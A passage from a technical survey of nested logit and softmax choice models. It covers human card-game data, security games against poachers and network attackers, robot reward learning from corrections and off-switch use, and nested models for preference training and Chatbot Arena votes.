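The human test has only one player, which reduces the model to a nested logit with chance events. The data come from a 2016 study by Laurence Hunt and colleagues. Four cards with values from 1 to 10 lie in two rows, and the player wins 60 points for picking the row with the larger sum and loses 50 for picking the other. At each of the first three stages, the player can guess or give up points to turn over another card, and at the fourth the player must guess.

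Ling and colleagues fitted one version with four lambdas shared by everyone, and another in which a neural network set the lambdas from age and education. They compared both with random choice. Lower log losses are better:

| | Whole game | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.833 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 0.693 |
| Four shared lambdas | 1.422 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 0.826 | 0.130 |
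| Lambdas from age and education | 1.419 | 0.874 | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.145 |

With four shared lambdas, the model gives the actions people took in a game a probability about 50% higher than random choice does. Adding age and education hardly improves the predictions overall and makes them worse for the last stage. Ling and colleagues suspect that the larger model's predictions for that stage were too confident, so rare mistakes lowered its score sharply. The fitted lambdas were lower for better-educated people and for those from their mid-twenties through their thirties, which agrees with the higher scores Hunt and colleagues had found for educated and middle-aged players. But this pattern adds little independent evidence, because age and education improve the predictions so little.

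Lambda fell by a factor of about ten from each stage to the next, which is compatible with people being about equally precise at all four stages. Ling and colleagues say they expected the fall, since each new card leads to ten possible situations. If all ten values are equally likely, each situation has a tenth of the weight in the equation, and a tenfold fall in lambda cancels this exactly. Without this difference in weight, the fall would mean that people became ten times as precise each time they turned over a card.

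The model with four separate lambdas has not been compared with one that uses a single beta. A fair single-beta model would hold precision constant after correcting for the probability of each situation, and it might predict nearly as well. Predicting better than random choice shows only that people respond to the points at stake.

### Later work

Ling and colleagues left open how to learn the structure of the game from data and how to extend their method to games in which both players can gain, such as the centipede game. *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, by Virk and colleagues, addresses the related problem of inferring payoffs and precision together in competitive games, but uses a single rationality parameter. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) cites Ling and colleagues' method and connects quantal response with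 software that learns by playing. Other researchers have used nested responses to model attackers who pick an area and then a target, where the defender wants to know how precise the attacker is at each step.

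## Attackers who pick an area and then a target

A ranger service with twenty patrols can't guard a thousand poaching sites at once, and poachers could use a fixed timetable to find the unguarded ones. Security researchers model the problem as a game with two moves. The defender first commits to a probability of protecting each target. The attacker then chooses a target, knowing these probabilities from watching the patrols but not knowing where the guards are today. Conitzer and Tambe name two programs that use such games, ARMOR at Los Angeles International Airport and IRIS at the US Federal Air Marshals.

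The basic version assumes that the attacker always picks the best target. Later versions use a softmax over all targets, so the attacker chooses noisily in a single stage with one rationality parameter, beta.

### Why the area might come first

In *Choices Are Not Independent*, Mai and Sinha (2022) replace the softmax with a nested logit. Their main example is a large forest with thousands of places to strike. They find it more natural for a poacher to pick a sub-region and then a place within it than to compare every place with every other.

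If poachers do choose this way, a softmax mispredicts where attacks go when the defender moves guards, because it assumes IIA. Suppose a forest has two regions with ten equally attractive sites each, so each site gets 5% of the attacks. Rangers then guard one site so closely that nobody attacks it. A softmax spreads that site's 5% evenly over the other 19 sites, so 47% of the displaced attacks stay in the same region. In a nested logit with beta1/beta2 = 0.5, 74% stay. A defender who relies on the softmax will therefore underestimate the extra danger to the other sites in the region.

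The softmax's predictions also depend on how the rangers draw their map. Dividing one region into twice as many cells, each worth as much as an old one, doubles the predicted odds of an attack there, but raises them by less in a nested logit with a ratio below one.

### A ratio for each area

Let x_j be the probability that the defender protects site j. The attacker's expected payoff there, u_j, falls in a straight line as x_j rises. In Mai and Sinha's model, the attacker strikes site j in area n with probability

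P(j) = [W_n^sigma_n / sum over all areas m of W_m^sigma_m] × [exp(lambda u_j) / W_n]

where W_n is the sum of exp(lambda u_k) over the sites in area n. The second factor is an ordinary softmax, so lambda is beta2, and all areas share it. The logarithm of W_n is beta2 times the area's inclusive value, so the first factor is a softmax over inclusive values in which area n has a beta1 of sigma_n × beta2. Each sigma_n is therefore the ratio beta1/beta2 for its area. Mai and Sinha restrict it to between 0 and 1. Their attacker distinguishes sites equally well in every area, but may respond more strongly to the overall value of some areas than of others.

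This version of the nested logit caused trouble in Heiss's travel data. Mai and Sinha describe the formula as derived from random utility, but that is true only when all areas have the same ratio. Otherwise, a rise in the price of ivory that adds the same value to every site would shift attacks from one area to another.

### Planning the patrols

The defender wants the plan with the highest expected payoff, given how the attacker will respond. Write D_j for the defender's payoff from an attack on site j, which rises with x_j. Against a one-stage attacker, a computer can guess a payoff t and check whether any plan achieves it. A plan does so exactly when

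[sum over all sites of exp(beta u_j) × (D_j − t)] ≥ 0

Each site adds a term that depends only on how well the defender protects that site. A change of variables turns the search for the best plan into a convex problem, which standard methods solve reliably. The computer checks whether any plan achieves a value t, then tries a higher value if one does and a lower value if none does.

Against a nested attacker, the contribution of area n (with lambda absorbed into u) is

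W_n^(sigma_n − 1) × [sum over sites in n of exp(u_j) × (D_j − t)]

The factor in front depends on every site in the area, so protecting one site changes that factor for all the others. The problem is no longer convex, so an ordinary solver can stop at a plan that is better than similar plans but not the best overall.

Mai and Sinha break the problem up along the same lines as the attacker's decision:

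- They give each area a fixed share of the guards, so that each area becomes a separate problem.
- Within an area, they fix W_n. The factor in front is then a constant, and the remaining problem is convex. They solve it for a range of values of W_n and keep the best.
- To find the best shares, they take the areas one at a time and work out the best result for each number of guards still available. They divide the guards into small units to keep this calculation finite.

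They prove that the result can come as close to the best plan as the user wants, though a closer result takes more computing time. In their tests, 100 budget levels gave a result within 0.1% of the one from 200 levels.

With 400 targets, the method took about 40 minutes on eight processor cores. With 2,500 targets, about the scale of the forest example, it took 2.7 hours for 5 areas and 6.1 hours for 500 areas. These times are short enough for a patrol plan that changes weekly.

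### The cost of assuming one stage

Mai and Sinha also measured what a defender loses by treating a nested attacker as a one-stage attacker. For each measurement, they generated eight random games, assigned targets to areas at random, drew each ratio between 0.5 and 1, and gave the defender enough guards for a fifth of the targets. They solved each game once with the true ratios and once with all ratios set to 1. They describe the resulting losses as significant.

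They write that the simulation shows the nested model "better models human response", but no people took part. The simulated attackers follow the nested formula by construction, so the experiment can only measure how much a defender loses by using the wrong model if the nested one is right. It may also overstate that loss. The one-stage defender keeps the true beta2 and assumes it applies to areas too, whereas a real analyst would fit a single beta to past attacks and probably get a value between the betas of the two stages.

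Suppose four sites lie in a forest and one by a lake. An attacker gains 2 at an unguarded site and loses 2 at a guarded one, and the defender can guard one site at a time. A defender who models the attacker with a single beta treats the five sites as identical, guards each 20% of the time and lets 80% of attacks succeed. If the attacker actually has a beta1 of 0.5 and a beta2 of 1, a third of attacks under this plan fall on the lake. The best plan guards the lake 33% of the time and each forest site 17%, and 78.9% of attacks succeed. Using a single beta therefore raises the share of attacks that succeed by about one percentage point. Fitting a different single beta wouldn't help, because the defender would still treat the five sites as identical. With 24 forest sites and five guards, the difference is 1.8 points.

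The valuation rule can matter more than this. Suppose the defender permanently guards two of the four forest sites. Under the inclusive value, the odds of an attacker choosing the forest fall by 29%, because the forest offers less variety. Under the mean-value rule they fall by 4%, and under the best-option rule they don't change, because the open sites are as good as before. If the randomness in the attacker's choices reflects error rather than taste, a defender who assumes the inclusive value will expect guarding the two sites to deter more attacks than it does.

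### Learning what the attacker wants

All these plans require the defender to know the attacker's payoffs and rationality parameters. *Learning Attacker Utilities in Nested-Logit Security Games*, a 2018 university course project by Ling and Oh, gives a method for inferring both from attacks. Four years later, Mai and Sinha knew of no earlier security game of this type with an attacker who follows a nested logit model.

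In Ling and Oh's version, beta1 is 1 and each area has its own beta2. A site's value is a linear function of its coverage x, c + w x, where c and w are unknown. The defender tries three patrol plans and keeps each in place long enough for attackers to learn it and respond.

Within an area, the log odds between two sites equal beta2 times the difference in their values. When the defender switches from the first plan to the second, the constants c cancel in the change in log odds, which leaves one equation for the two slopes w. The third plan gives a second equation, so both slopes can be solved for. This first step yields only the product of beta2 and value, as in any softmax with unknown payoffs. Ling and Oh separate the two by looking at how attacks shift between areas. The log odds between areas change by the same amount as the difference in their inclusive values. Each inclusive value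 is 1/beta2 times a quantity already determined in the first step, so two changes of plan are enough to solve for the beta2 of two areas.

If the analyst already knows each beta2, learning the payoffs takes about as many observed attacks as in a one-stage model. The number needed rises as attacks on the least popular target become rarer. A very precise attacker almost never attacks bad targets, so the analyst learns little about them.

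Learning beta2 is harder. Ling and Oh simulated two areas with two targets each and true values of 1.5 and 2 for beta2. Their estimates of beta2 were much worse than their estimates of c and w, although they estimated c and w with beta2 already known. They point to a denominator in their formula that can come close to zero. With the true values from their test, it is about −0.005. The three plans change the total attractiveness of the second area by less than 4%, so they give little information about how attackers respond to it. Plans that shift guards from one whole area to another would be more informative. The test is also an odd model of security, since two of the four targets become more attractive when the defender guards them more.

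Fitting a nested logit to past attacks by maximum likelihood needs no special plans, but it can produce a poor fit that goes unnoticed. *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* uses eight data sets on ordinary choices to compare standard solvers with a method that guarantees a nearly best fit. In the hardest case where all three standard solvers failed, the best result from five attempts with each was still 4.31% below the guaranteed fit. Computing time for the guarantee can grow exponentially with the number of separate ratios. Planning patrols for 500 areas may take six hours, but estimating a separate ratio for each area with this guarantee would probably take too long to be practical.

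### Attackers who move through a network

Smugglers and hackers often have to cross a network to reach their goal, and may pass several protected points on the way. Mai, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *Tackling Stackelberg Network Interdiction against a Boundedly Rational Adversary*, model such an attacker as choosing the next point by softmax, accounting for the value of the rest of the route. The defender decides in advance how to spread guards over a set of critical points.

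The attacker has the same beta at every point, so the model amounts to a single softmax over complete routes and ignores their overlap, as the plain recursive logit does for drivers. The number of routes grows exponentially with the size of the network, but the common beta lets Mai and colleagues sum over all of them by solving one system of linear equations. This shortcut isn't available in the nested recursive logit.

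Even with one beta, the best defence is hard to find because the problem isn't convex. Mai and colleagues first solve an easier problem in which the attacker may pass only one critical point, then use the solution as a starting point for the full problem. They prove that the easier problem gives a good approximation when moving between critical points carries a high penalty for the attacker.

They tested the method on random networks of 20 to 100 points with a beta of 0.5. A simpler method, which estimates the defender's payoff from 1,000 sampled routes, achieved 93% to 97% of the first method's payoff. Four fifths of the points in these networks were critical, so most routes would cross several. The good results therefore don't depend on the condition in the proof. The test doesn't measure how well the method works against real attackers, whose beta might well differ between the edge of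 a network and its centre.

### Copies of the same server

Computer networks contain many near-identical machines, which group naturally into nests. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) study a defender who places decoys among 16 machines. Several are copies, including three servers with the Log4Shell vulnerability and two gateways with the Ripple20 vulnerability. The attacker chooses according to a softmax with one beta.

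The standard plan against a perfect attacker makes these five machines equally attractive and assumes that the attacker will break the tie in the defender's favour, which would give the defender a payoff of −76.92. A softmax attacker instead splits attacks evenly among the five, and the actual payoff is about −77.4. Rahman and colleagues found that planning for a noisy attacker did better in all 36 combinations of assumed and true beta, by 0.03 to 0.49 points. With an older system for scoring vulnerabilities, the tied machines differ much more in their value to the defender, and the standard plan's actual payoff is about 17 points lower than expected.

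Rahman and colleagues call the nested logit "an immediate step" for future work, because the copies form natural groups. A rough calculation suggests that nesting would change little in the first game. Under softmax, the two gateways receive 40% of the attacks on the five tied machines. If attackers choose a type of machine first and beta1/beta2 is 0.5, the gateways receive 45%. The defender loses about 1.3 points more from an attack on a gateway than from one on a server, so the payoff from the standard plan would fall by only another 0.06.

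### Evidence from people

Rahman and colleagues report that studies testing one-stage models of attackers on people in security games typically find a beta between 0.5 and 2. Mai and Sinha note that others have refined the softmax by changing how attackers weigh payoffs and probabilities, but that these variants still ignore similarities between targets. No published experiment appears to have compared one-stage and nested responses in human attackers.

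Crime records are a possible substitute. *Location, Location, Location* (Vandeviver and Bernasco, 2019) studied 679 burglaries by 577 burglars in Ghent, Belgium, to find out whether burglars consider both the neighbourhood and the house. The city had about 138,000 homes in 193 residential neighbourhoods. The paper uses a conditional logit, a one-stage model that combines neighbourhood and house features into a single value for each house. A nested logit fitted to the same burglaries could estimate beta1/beta2 from how burglaries increase with the number of homes in a neighbourhood. If two neighbourhoods have equally attractive homes but one has twice as many, the larger one should have twice as many burglaries at a ratio of 1, and 41% more at a ratio of 0.5. A ratio below 1 could still come from burglars who compare all the houses at once and prefer certain neighbourhoods.

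An experiment could use the forest with two regions of ten equal sites each, and pay participants for successful raids. If the experimenter closes nine of the ten sites in one region, the predicted share of attacks in that region is 9% under softmax and 24% under a nested logit with a ratio of 0.5. A few dozen choices should be enough to tell these apart. Participants who value a region by its best site, or by the mean value of their later choice, would still choose that region half the time. Closing only one site would be a poor test, because the predictions would be 47.4% and 48.7%, and telling them apart would take thousands of choices.

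## People who choose how to correct a robot

Ling and Oh's defender infers what attackers want from where they strike. A household robot must likewise infer what its owner wants from what the owner does. In this process, called reward learning, the robot tries to recover a reward function, which gives a value to every path it could take. Such functions are hard to write by hand, because one that keeps a robot arm a sensible distance from people in one room may let it come too close in another, or make it take absurd detours.

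### Learning a reward from noisy choices

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) treat many kinds of human reaction as a choice from a set of options. The designer has to specify the options and what each would make the robot do. With an off switch, the person can either press it, which makes the robot stay where it is, or leave the robot alone, which lets it finish its path. With a physical correction, the options are all the pushes the person could have given, and each push bends the planned path smoothly through a new point.

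Write r(c) for the reward of the path that option c leads to. The person picks c by a softmax, with probability proportional to exp(beta × r(c)). The robot starts with a belief about which reward functions are likely, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

[new belief in r] is proportional to [old belief in r] × [probability of the person's choice if r is true]

If the robot receives several pieces of feedback, it can multiply their probabilities, using a separate beta for each type. This works well when the robot has asked for a particular type, such as a demonstration. When people can choose the type, multiplying this way ignores the evidence in that choice. For example, an owner who switches the robot off when a push would have been just as easy probably thinks that no push would have helped.

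### First the type of feedback, then the feedback

Jeon and colleagues use this evidence by modeling the choice in two stages. The person first picks a type of feedback, such as the off switch or a correction, and then an option of that type. Their parameter for the first stage, beta0, is beta1 in the notation used here, and their parameter for feedback type i, beta_i, is beta2_i. The second stage is the usual softmax, in which P(c|i), the probability of option c given type i, is proportional to exp(beta2_i r(c)).

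The value of a type is the mean reward of the noisy choice that follows, and the first stage is a softmax over these means:

M_i = [sum over options c of type i of P(c|i) × r(c)]

P(i) = exp(beta1 M_i) / [sum over types h of exp(beta1 M_h)]

The split separates a poor choice of method from clumsy execution. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a heavy, unintuitive robot that people struggle to push where they want. Suppose a push can put the arm on a good path, worth 1, or a bad one, worth −1, and switching it off is worth 0.5. The model gives three quite different people:

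| Person | beta1 | beta2 for pushes | Chooses to push | Push succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful and skilled | 5 | 5 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| Careful but clumsy | 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 73% |
| Careless but skilled | 0.5 | 5 | 56% | over 99.9% |

The clumsy person has good reason to use the off switch often, because their pushes are worth only 0.46 on average. The third person pushes as well as the first but picks the type of feedback almost at random, so a single beta can't describe both behaviors.

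The first stage uses mean reward instead of the inclusive value, so the model is only related to nested logit and does not reduce to a single softmax when the parameters are equal. For example, if 99 possible pushes and the off switch are all equally good, the two-stage model gives the off switch a probability of 50% whatever the betas, while a single softmax over all 100 options gives it 1%. Mean reward is more sensible here because most possible pushes are useless, but someone who doesn't foresee their own clumsiness will keep pushing when the off switch would be better.

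The model also leaves out effort. Jeon and colleagues suggest adding it, since people may avoid a tiring type of feedback unless the robot would learn a lot from it.

### What the robot learns from the option not used

Jeon and colleagues tested the model in a simulated grid where a robot must reach a goal and some squares contain lava. The reward function has two unknown weights, one for the goal and one for the lava. A simulated person can correct the robot's path or switch it off. One robot interprets only the feedback it receives, and the other also considers the type of feedback the person did not use.

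In one layout, every available correction leads through lava, so switching the robot off is the best response. The robot that considers both types of feedback becomes more confident that lava is bad. In another layout, a correction is best. The person could have stopped the robot but chose to redirect it, so the robot infers that reaching the goal matters.

A calculation shows how much the first stage can add. Suppose the robot is about to cross lava, and every path the person could push it onto also crosses lava. Stopping is worth 0. Reaching the goal across the lava is worth 1 if lava is harmless and −1 if it is bad, and the robot initially thinks these are equally likely. Let beta2 be 1 for both types of feedback.

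| beta1 assumed by the robot | Belief that lava is bad after a switch-off | Belief that lava is bad after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 81% | 36% |
| 5 | 93% | 3% |
| 10 | 98% | under 0.1% |

In the first row, the robot learns nothing from the type of feedback. It learns only from the person pressing the switch instead of letting it carry on, which makes the robot think it more likely that lava is bad. As beta1 rises, the decision not to correct the robot becomes stronger evidence.

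In simulations, Jeon and colleagues measured regret, the reward a robot loses in new environments by acting on what it has learned instead of on the true reward function. The two robots did equally well when beta1 was zero, and the advantage of the robot that considered both types grew as beta1 increased. But the simulated people followed the two-stage model exactly and the robot knew their beta1, so the result only shows how much information the choice of type would contain if people chose this way.

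### When the robot assumes the wrong beta1

A real robot would not know beta1. Jeon and colleagues therefore simulated people with a true beta1 of 0, 2.5, 5 or 7.5, and had the robot assume values from 0 to 10. They compared the robot's belief with the one it would have reached using the true beta1, and calculated the robot's expected regret. They averaged the results over 50 randomly drawn reward functions.

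By far the worst case was a person with a true beta1 of zero, who picks the type of feedback at random. A robot that assumed this choice was deliberate ended up with a badly distorted belief and high regret. For the other three true values, a wrong assumption changed the belief very little.

The last column of the lava table shows how the damage arises. Suppose lava is bad, and the person picks the type of feedback by coin toss and gives a correction. All the corrections cross lava, so the correction is no evidence of whether lava is bad, and a robot with beta1 correctly set to zero keeps its probability at 50%. A robot that assumes a beta1 of 5 infers that anyone who minded lava would have used the off switch, and assigns a 97% probability to lava being harmless. The opposite mistake is milder, since a robot that ignores a deliberate switch-off assigns a 73% probability to lava being bad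 when it could have assigned 93%. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping the first stage when a person seems to choose the type of feedback poorly.

They also found that assuming the true beta1 did not always give the lowest regret. This may be partly because they averaged regret over reward functions drawn at random from the robot's belief, and an overconfident robot can score better on that measure. If a robot correctly gives one of two reward functions a 70% chance, acting on a random draw picks the wrong one 42% of the time. An overconfident robot that always acts on the more likely one is wrong only 30% of the time.

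### A beta for each type of feedback

The second-stage parameters need estimating too. Many studies leave beta out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1 for every type. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) instead estimated beta for each type in a calibration phase. They gave the person a known reward function to pursue, collected feedback, and found the beta that made this feedback most probable.

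Ghosal and colleagues first tested this on simulated people in a grid of coloured squares, who gave feedback through demonstrations, comparisons between two paths, and emergency stops. The calibration used four reward functions with five pieces of feedback each. Robots that used the fitted betas did about as well as robots given the true ones. Robots that used the default beta of 1 did much worse when people were noisier than that value implies.

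Overestimating beta did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks the worse of two paths whose rewards differ by 1. Under the true reward function, this mistake has a probability of 27% if beta is 1 but only 0.7% if beta is 5. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this probability falls exponentially as the assumed beta rises. A robot that wrongly assumes a beta of 5 therefore nearly rules out the true reward function after a single mistake.

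They also argue that a low beta is safe with a perfect chooser, since the true reward function would then be among the best-fitting ones whatever beta the robot assumes. The proof fails when a second reward function favours the same choice by a wider margin, because that function then fits better than the true one at any finite beta above zero. The case for a cautious, low beta therefore rests mainly on the simulations and on the harm slips can cause.

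People also make systematic mistakes, which a softmax describes badly. Fitting beta to demonstrations helped when simulated people were short-sighted or paid attention only to the most intense moments of a path. It did not help when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. For those people, the best-fitting beta changed from one reward function to another, so a beta fitted on one transferred poorly to others. Even where fitting beta helped, robots with an exact model of the bias often did much better.

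The parameters also affect which type of feedback a robot should ask for. In another experiment by Jeon and colleagues, where people never made mistakes, demonstrations were best at first and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that this order depends on beta. The robot learns more from a demonstration when people are precise, because a demonstration is a choice among all possible paths, but it learns more from a comparison when they are erratic, even if beta is the same for both types. An erratic demonstrator often picks a path that reveals little, whereas the robot can select two paths that would be informative to compare.

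Ghosal and colleagues then tested the method on seven people, aged 21 to 58. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The researchers made the demonstration controls slippery so that demonstrations would be harder to give than comparisons. They fitted the betas to four of the reward functions and tested them on the fifth. Fitting beta improved what the robot learned from demonstrations and made no difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The gain was especially large when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request.

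The study had seven participants and used controls designed to be difficult, so it shows only that precision can differ between types of feedback and that correcting for this can help. It provides no evidence about beta1, because participants never chose the type of feedback. An experiment could measure beta1 by giving people a known reward function and letting them either switch the robot off or correct it, while varying which option works better.

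### Six types of feedback

More recent work covers more types of feedback but still leaves out the choice between them. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They trained robots and simulated cars in ten environments, with 10,000 examples of each type. In the main comparison, they assumed that feedback contained no errors, which corresponds to an infinite beta.

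Descriptions, and comparisons between described groups, generally worked best, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. In three of the environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. Descriptions may work less well when people provide them, because the computer calculated the average true reward of each group of situations, and few people could supply 10,000 such numbers accurately. Metz and colleagues also tested noisy feedback by adding noise to the rewards they used to generate each type, but they note that studies with people would have to establish how much noise is realistic.

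### Preference training of language models

Chatbot developers usually decide the order of feedback types themselves. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that a language model often learns from demonstrations first and then from preferences. To collect preferences, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A separate reward model learns to score answers so that a softmax over the two scores predicts which answer people choose. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) says this single-stage rule is heavily used.

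In this setting, the nests would be groups of similar answers rather than types of feedback. Pitis reports a 2023 result by Wanqiao Xu and colleagues that a reward model trained under the single-stage rule systematically misranks answers when one category has many near-duplicates. Pitis again proposes the nested logit as the remedy, but its use in preference training was still "an open direction" in July 2026. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a language model trained this way.

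In the closest work, *Beyond Pairwise*, Tang and Feng (2026) trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral on choices from sets of more than two answers. They used a single softmax and a model of rankings. Both consistently beat the competing methods tested, but neither groups answers into nests.

Other papers deal with duplicates without a second rationality parameter. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that adding a copy of an answer should not change the learned reward function. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) measures how similar the options are and discounts near-duplicates when the model chooses, so nobody has to draw a tree in advance. Adding an exact copy then has no effect, as long as the model represents both copies identically.

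In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a nested logit to analyse 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The usual ranking gives each chatbot one score and predicts votes from the difference in scores. Their nested logit instead groups the chatbots by developer, then generation, then product line.

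The log odds are beta1 times the difference in scores when two models come from different nests, and beta2 times the difference when they share a nest, because the first stage then drops out. Votes between related models should therefore be more one-sided than the usual ranking predicts, with log odds larger by a factor of beta2/beta1.

| Pair of models | beta2/beta1 | 95% interval | beta1/beta2 | beta2/beta1 with ties included |
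|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 0.73 | 1.21 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 0.79 | 1.23 |
| Other models from one developer | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 0.89 | 1.13 |

For two versions of one model, a predicted win rate of 70% becomes 76%. The betas rise from the outer nests to the inner ones, as random utility requires. One explanation is that two related models share most of what a voter likes or dislikes, so the vote depends on the few details that differ. Voters also declared more ties between related models, and the estimate for versions of the same model depends a good deal on how the analysis treats those ties.

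The practical gain was small. A correction with four to six extra parameters predicted unseen votes better, but mostly because it also modelled ties. It barely changed the ranking. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the correction unchanged to newly released models, they could not establish that it improved the predicted odds of winning.

The same pattern could matter for training, because preference data often pair two answers from the same model. If people compare similar answers more decisively, a reward model with one beta will exaggerate the difference in quality between them. A developer could allow for this by using a higher beta for similar pairs, which would be a simple nested logit. Bakshi and colleagues present the problem only as a hypothesis, since the Arena scores describe a model's average appeal over many prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt.

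Learning the nests from such data would be harder than using nests fixed in advance. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues studied a related model in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), in which hidden tastes follow a normal distribution and can be correlated between any two options. They proved that votes on pairs can never fully reveal these correlations, but choices of the best of three can. For example, if all options are equally good on average, votes on every pair split evenly, however similar the two options are. Adding a third option reveals the similarity, as in the red and blue bus example.

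The benefit on real data was modest. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues predicted people's preferences between two items from their ranking of four others. Learning correlations from three-way choices raised accuracy from 66% with a plain logit to 68% on one set of sushi rankings, and made almost no difference for jokes and films.

Bakshi and colleagues ran a three-answer test on chatbots, with language models as judges. Across all prompts, adding a near-copy of an answer took votes mostly from the original, as a nested logit predicts. Within a single prompt, the case that matters for a reward model, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges.
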